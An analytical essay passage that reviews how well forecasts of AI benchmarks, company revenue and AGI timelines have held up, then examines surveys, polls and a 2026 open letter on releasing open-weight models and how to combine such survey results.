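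The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey missed by much more. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of eighteen months of forecasts. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

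A third forecast is still open because of its wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website, had a median of August 2035 in the summer of 2025, from only 18 forecasters. It requires that the AI worked independently and that a peer-reviewed journal published the proof. A forecaster who expected an AI to produce the proof in 2026 but expected peer review to be slow could sensibly have given a later date than someone who expected the proof in 2027.

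Exact wording also mattered in scoring one of LEAP's forecasts about governments. In May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but many readers would have thought the predicted event had happened within days of the survey.

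### Benchmarks, revenue and the wider economy

Most other forecasts that have come due concern company revenue and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts for 2025 that 421 volunteers made in an online survey. Todd's review covers LEAP and several other sources. The table combines figures from both reviews with the institute's own.

| Forecast | Who made it | Median | Outcome |
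|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | Volunteers | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Volunteers | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
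| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The programming forecast went wrong fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

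The test behind this apparent five-year error is very small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had fifteen problems and that the best earlier models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and Todd's 53% meant about eight. If the fifteen are a random draw from similar problems, a model that solves five could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecasters certainly underestimated the score, but it is a less precise measure of ability than a percentage suggests.

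The experts' forecast of task length has held up a little better, though METR's May result already came close to it. Todd had predicted a task length of six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

The volunteers did much better on FrontierMath than Todd did later. They forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were right to within a percentage point. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number between the old and new trends. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and a score that keeps doubling goes from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

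Nearly everyone underestimated revenue. The survey form contributed to the volunteers' error by giving them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI data that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Many of the volunteers who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error.

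The volunteers' forecasts were less accurate on risk. Their median estimates of the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025 were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three related ratings from one company are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill.

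Some forecasts have been accurate or too high. The volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd says that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Many of LEAP's forecasts of real-world effects can't be scored until 2030, including the median expert's forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US working hours that year.

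### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the slowest groups and AI experts as somewhat better. He judges the leaders of AI companies to have been too optimistic, but "only a little", since what they promised in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. That judgment is generous, because eighteen months is three times as long as they promised. Still, the leaders' errors were smaller than those of experts who expected a score in 2030 and saw it within weeks.

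The best-documented forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The result also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario was too low on revenue. Its forecast for the largest AI company was $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

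The same group has since moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the member with the earliest forecast had given this a 50% chance of happening by around the start of 2029. Much of the new forecast depends on METR's one rough estimate of the speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times.

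### From slow benchmark forecasts to slow superintelligence forecasts

If experts underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, superintelligence may also arrive earlier than the table suggests. Some evidence supports this. Most of the errors went in the same direction, and the institute found in an earlier study that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. People's short-term and long-term expectations are also related. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Programming is also one of the skills that AI would use to speed up its own development.

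Epoch AI found that people with early HLMI dates and people with later ones scored about the same on their forecasts for 2025. The later group was slightly ahead, but by a margin that could easily be chance. If the argument were right, we would expect the early group to have done better, so the result doesn't support it. This is only a weak test, because 90% of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2040 and there were few real sceptics to compare them with, but it is the most direct evidence available.

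The superforecasters' predictions don't fit the argument either. Todd found that they underestimated recent progress the most, yet their AGI date of 2047 is three years earlier than the experts'. They also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years before the experts do. If underestimating benchmark progress translated directly into later AGI forecasts, the superforecasters' dates should have been later than the experts'.

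The misses also aren't independent, so ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. According to Todd, much depended on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. A forecaster who expected it to end would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and task length.

Forecasters can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because some think high scores would mean it is close and others think most of the work would remain. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view has little reason to change their forecast when benchmark scores rise faster than expected. The date of HLMI also depends on the last abilities AI acquires, and mathematics turned out to be an early one.

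A reader who accepts the argument still has to decide how far to move the date. On OSWorld, scores rose by 48 points in 2025 when the volunteers expected about 36, so progress was roughly a third faster than forecast. If progress toward AGI is also a third faster, LEAP's 24 years from spring 2026 become 18, which puts AGI in 2044. On FrontierMath, AI got nearly as far in about thirteen months as Todd had expected it to get by 2030, which is at least four times as fast. At four times the speed, the same calculation gives 2032. The track record supports an earlier date, but it isn't enough to choose between moving it by six years and by eighteen, because nothing in it shows which benchmark is the better guide.

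Comparing the AGI dates of LEAP's most accurate members with everyone else's would eventually be a better test, since its experts disagree much more than the volunteers did. Smaller polls can do the same by adding a few questions that events will settle within a year, then reporting the superintelligence forecasts of the more accurate half separately. They would need to repeat this over several years, because in a year when AI moves faster than most people expect, the forecasters who predicted fast progress will score best whether or not they know anything the others don't.

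## Judging what experts and the public think of open release

An opinion about what companies should do can't be checked against later events. To judge a claim that experts oppose or support open release, a reader can only examine the survey question and who answered it. Only two sizeable surveys of experts seem to have included such a question, and their headline results point in opposite directions.

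### Two surveys of specialists

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 people on how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs", the companies trying to build AGI, should do. One statement was that labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they can demonstrate that doing so is safe enough. Most respondents agreed, and seven (13.7%) disagreed. The average response was 1.3 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

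In the summer of 2024 the UCL team asked AI researchers whether they agreed with a shorter statement, "Advanced AI models should be open-source". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agreed.

Someone who wants companies to test their advanced models and then publish them could agree with both statements. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar policy, with several levels of openness based on a model's proven safety and the risk of misuse. The answer format may also have widened the apparent disagreement. Both surveys asked people to agree or disagree, so agreement bias would have made the 2023 respondents look more cautious than they were and the 2024 respondents more enthusiastic about openness.

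Respondents could reject the 2023 statement only if they thought a lab should be allowed to publish a powerful model without first showing that it is safe. Schuett and colleagues first labelled the item "No open-sourcing", then changed the label to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misconceptions. The old label remains in the paper's appendix, and a writer who relied on it could easily report, wrongly, that experts oppose all open release.

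People who tend to agree with statements will have done so throughout the survey, so comparing this statement with the other 49 is more informative than looking at its raw level of agreement. On average, 4.6% of respondents disagreed with a statement, and about three times that share disagreed with the one on open-sourcing. It ranked 37th of 50 in average agreement, well behind the statement on outside audits of models, which 98% supported. These specialists favoured a restriction on open release, but less firmly than most of the other precautions on the list.

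Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people based on their knowledge of AGI safety and governance and their availability. They acknowledge that the list probably favoured experts they knew. About half the respondents worked at AGI labs. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. In *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) report that two outside evaluators thought highly of the study but raised sampling bias as a limitation.

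The UCL sample is far larger and has different problems. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site, and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, which matches the 4% that Grace quotes. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, where many people need open weights for their own research. The team deliberately left "open-source" undefined and warns that the answers depend on what each person took it to mean.

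Neither survey describes expert opinion in December 2026. The 2023 respondents answered within two months of GPT-4's release, and some may have been thinking of the models of that time and others of AGI. The 2024 respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out. Other evidence is even weaker. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cited the YouCongress poll, with its loaded question about weapons of mass destruction, as its source for what experts thought.

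Two organisations with a stake in the debate have also published polls, and each result suited the organisation that paid for it. OpenUK, which represents the UK's open technology sector, announced in October 2023 that 75% of business professionals wanted large language models to be open, according to Angert (2023), in *Research*. Seven weeks earlier AIPI, which campaigns for guardrails, had announced that US voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models by two to one. Both results could be accurate, because the polls asked different people differently worded questions.

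### Why an open letter is not a poll

The most visible show of support for open models in 2026 was Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By August about 270 organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The signers ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

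A letter records only the organisations that agreed to sign it. Nobody outside the campaign knows how many others read this one and declined, or never saw it. If 10,000 technology companies could have signed, the 270 signatures would be consistent with any level of support from 2.7% to 100%. Each signature also represents a whole organisation, whatever its staff think, so OpenAI's counts the same as that of a start-up with five employees.

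A missing signature does not mean opposition either. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If asked the balanced question from earlier, he would presumably choose publishing after tests, and so might some of the signers.

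Signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a frontier model. Much of its case for open weights concerns cheaper, specialised models for everyday work, with frontier models kept for the hardest problems. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign while keeping their own best models closed. Counting them as supporters of "open-source release of frontier models" would attribute to them a position they haven't taken.

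Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, collects objections to the letter in *AI #179 Part 2*. He thinks open frontier models are inherently unsafe, so he is not neutral, but he makes a good point about money. Companies gain when the things customers buy alongside their products get cheaper. Free models leave customers with more to spend on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud services, and neither company is offering to publish its own core software. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its interest is the opposite. These interests make it hard to treat the 270 signatures as independent judgements, though they don't show which side is right.

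Mowshowitz also argues that the companies gave up nothing by signing. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the letter and, around the same time, told reporters that a petition by AI company employees to pace AI development was "very important". These positions are consistent, but a poll, unlike a letter, can make people choose between speed and caution.

His other main objection concerns safety. The signers argue that open models may be safer because many people can examine them, as with open-source software. Mowshowitz replies that this advantage mostly doesn't carry over to weights. A programmer can read source code, find a bug and publish a fix, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Amodei similarly disputed the claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The signers have a point that outsiders can test an open model in ways a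 company might not allow with a closed one. A pollster could include both arguments in a balanced question, which may be the letter's best use in studying opinion.

### Polls about blocking and restricting releases

With so little direct evidence, people rely instead on polls about government control of AI. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk", and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment.

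The 80% includes people who would let a company publish the weights of a model that passes its tests and people who would still object, so it doesn't measure opposition to open release. The question also covered closed systems and didn't specify how large the risk had to be.

Even on government control, opinion was less settled than the 80% suggests. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. By contrast, the four published answers to the question about disclosing safety tests add up to 100%, with no undecided respondents. Many people who supported new rules may have had only a vague idea of how the rules would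 work.

Forecasts of regulation are also a poor measure of whether experts support it, because an expert who strongly opposes a restriction could give the same forecast as one who is campaigning for it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict a release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

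The panelists reasoned about what governments were likely to do. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to new EU powers that took effect in August 2026, and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold models back voluntarily. Someone who wants strict limits on release could therefore still give a low probability, because they expect companies to impose the limits themselves. The forecast also covers closed models, so it would come true if a government delayed one closed model without restricting any open ones.

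### Combining the two answers

The invented poll asks about both superintelligence and open release, but separate totals for the two questions don't show how many respondents hold both views. Suppose 60% of respondents expect superintelligence within ten years and 55% oppose open release. A reporter might write that most people expect superintelligence and want the models kept closed.

The two percentages add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must hold both views. At most 55% can, because only 55% oppose open release. In general, if a share *a* of respondents holds one view and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both is at least *a* + *b* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The table shows both extremes and the overlap if the two views are unrelated (0.60 × 0.55 = 33%).

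| | Smallest overlap | Unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect it within ten years and oppose open release | 15% | 33% | 55% |
| Expect it within ten years, don't oppose | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| Don't expect it within ten years, oppose | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 18% | 40% |
| **Opposition among those who expect it** | 25% | 55% | 92% |
| **Opposition among everyone else** | 100% | 55% | 0% |

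The same two headline figures could arise whether all or none of the people who doubt early superintelligence oppose open release. To find out how many do, the organisers need a cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers. They can produce one from the existing responses if the same people answered both questions, but not if the forecast comes from a survey of researchers and the stance from a poll of voters.

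Cross-tabulating timelines against views on open release requires a fairly large sample. If 600 of 1,000 respondents expect superintelligence within ten years, the margin of error on the difference in opposition to open release between them and the other 400 is about six percentage points. With 200 respondents split in the same proportion, it is about 14 points, so a conference poll of that size could detect only a strong connection between timelines and opposition. Weighting would widen both margins.

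The UCL team already has data that could help, because it asked the same researchers whether advanced models should be open-source and whether AGI was inevitable. 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues compare views on inevitability with several other answers, but not with views on open-source models. That comparison would be useful, although the survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out.

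The comparisons they do report suggest that the connection could go either way. The preference for fast development among researchers who thought AGI inevitable might incline them towards open release. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable), which could make them warier of it.

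### Why early dates could lead to either stance

The argument that weights should stay closed because superintelligence may arrive soon depends on publication being permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that later improvements can make a model more capable than it was when its developer tested it. Someone who expects dangerous abilities in 2050 can support publication now and reconsider in the 2040s, but someone who expects them in 2029 may think that a model published this year is only a few improvements away from having them, or that a habit of publishing will be hard to break in time.

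But having little time left is also a reason to let more people work on safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some research on alignment and on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights. This is a stronger argument for giving researchers access than for publishing the weights to everyone. Mowshowitz mentions a proposal to let researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online, although the weights might still leak.

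The fear that one company would end up with all the power is harder to address by giving selected researchers access, because whoever controls the leading models now would still control them. Open release may seem more urgent to people with that fear if they expect superintelligence sooner.

Expecting superintelligence to arrive late doesn't determine someone's view of open release either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the benefits of publishing a model may outweigh the added risk when it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Someone who expects AI to stay at roughly its present level might favour publication for that reason, but someone else with the same forecast might oppose it because of fraud or cyberattacks, which don't require superintelligence.

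Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that nobody can consistently believe in AGI and favour open source. Mowshowitz calls this an overstatement, since a person can expect AGI and still favour publishing models up to some level of ability. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, thinks most people who discuss open models don't deeply believe in the AGI that people inside the labs expect. If Mollick is right, a cross-tabulation should show more support for open release among people who expect superintelligence late or never.

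The invented poll can't detect that last position, because its question doesn't specify how capable the frontier models are. The organisers could ask about publication twice, once for today's most capable models and once for a system that meets their definition of superintelligence. If people who expect early superintelligence were as willing as others to support publishing today's models, but far less willing to support publishing the superintelligent system, they would mostly be objecting to its level of ability rather than to openness itself. The organisers should still put the second question to respondents who think such a system will never exist, and ask them to suppose that it does.
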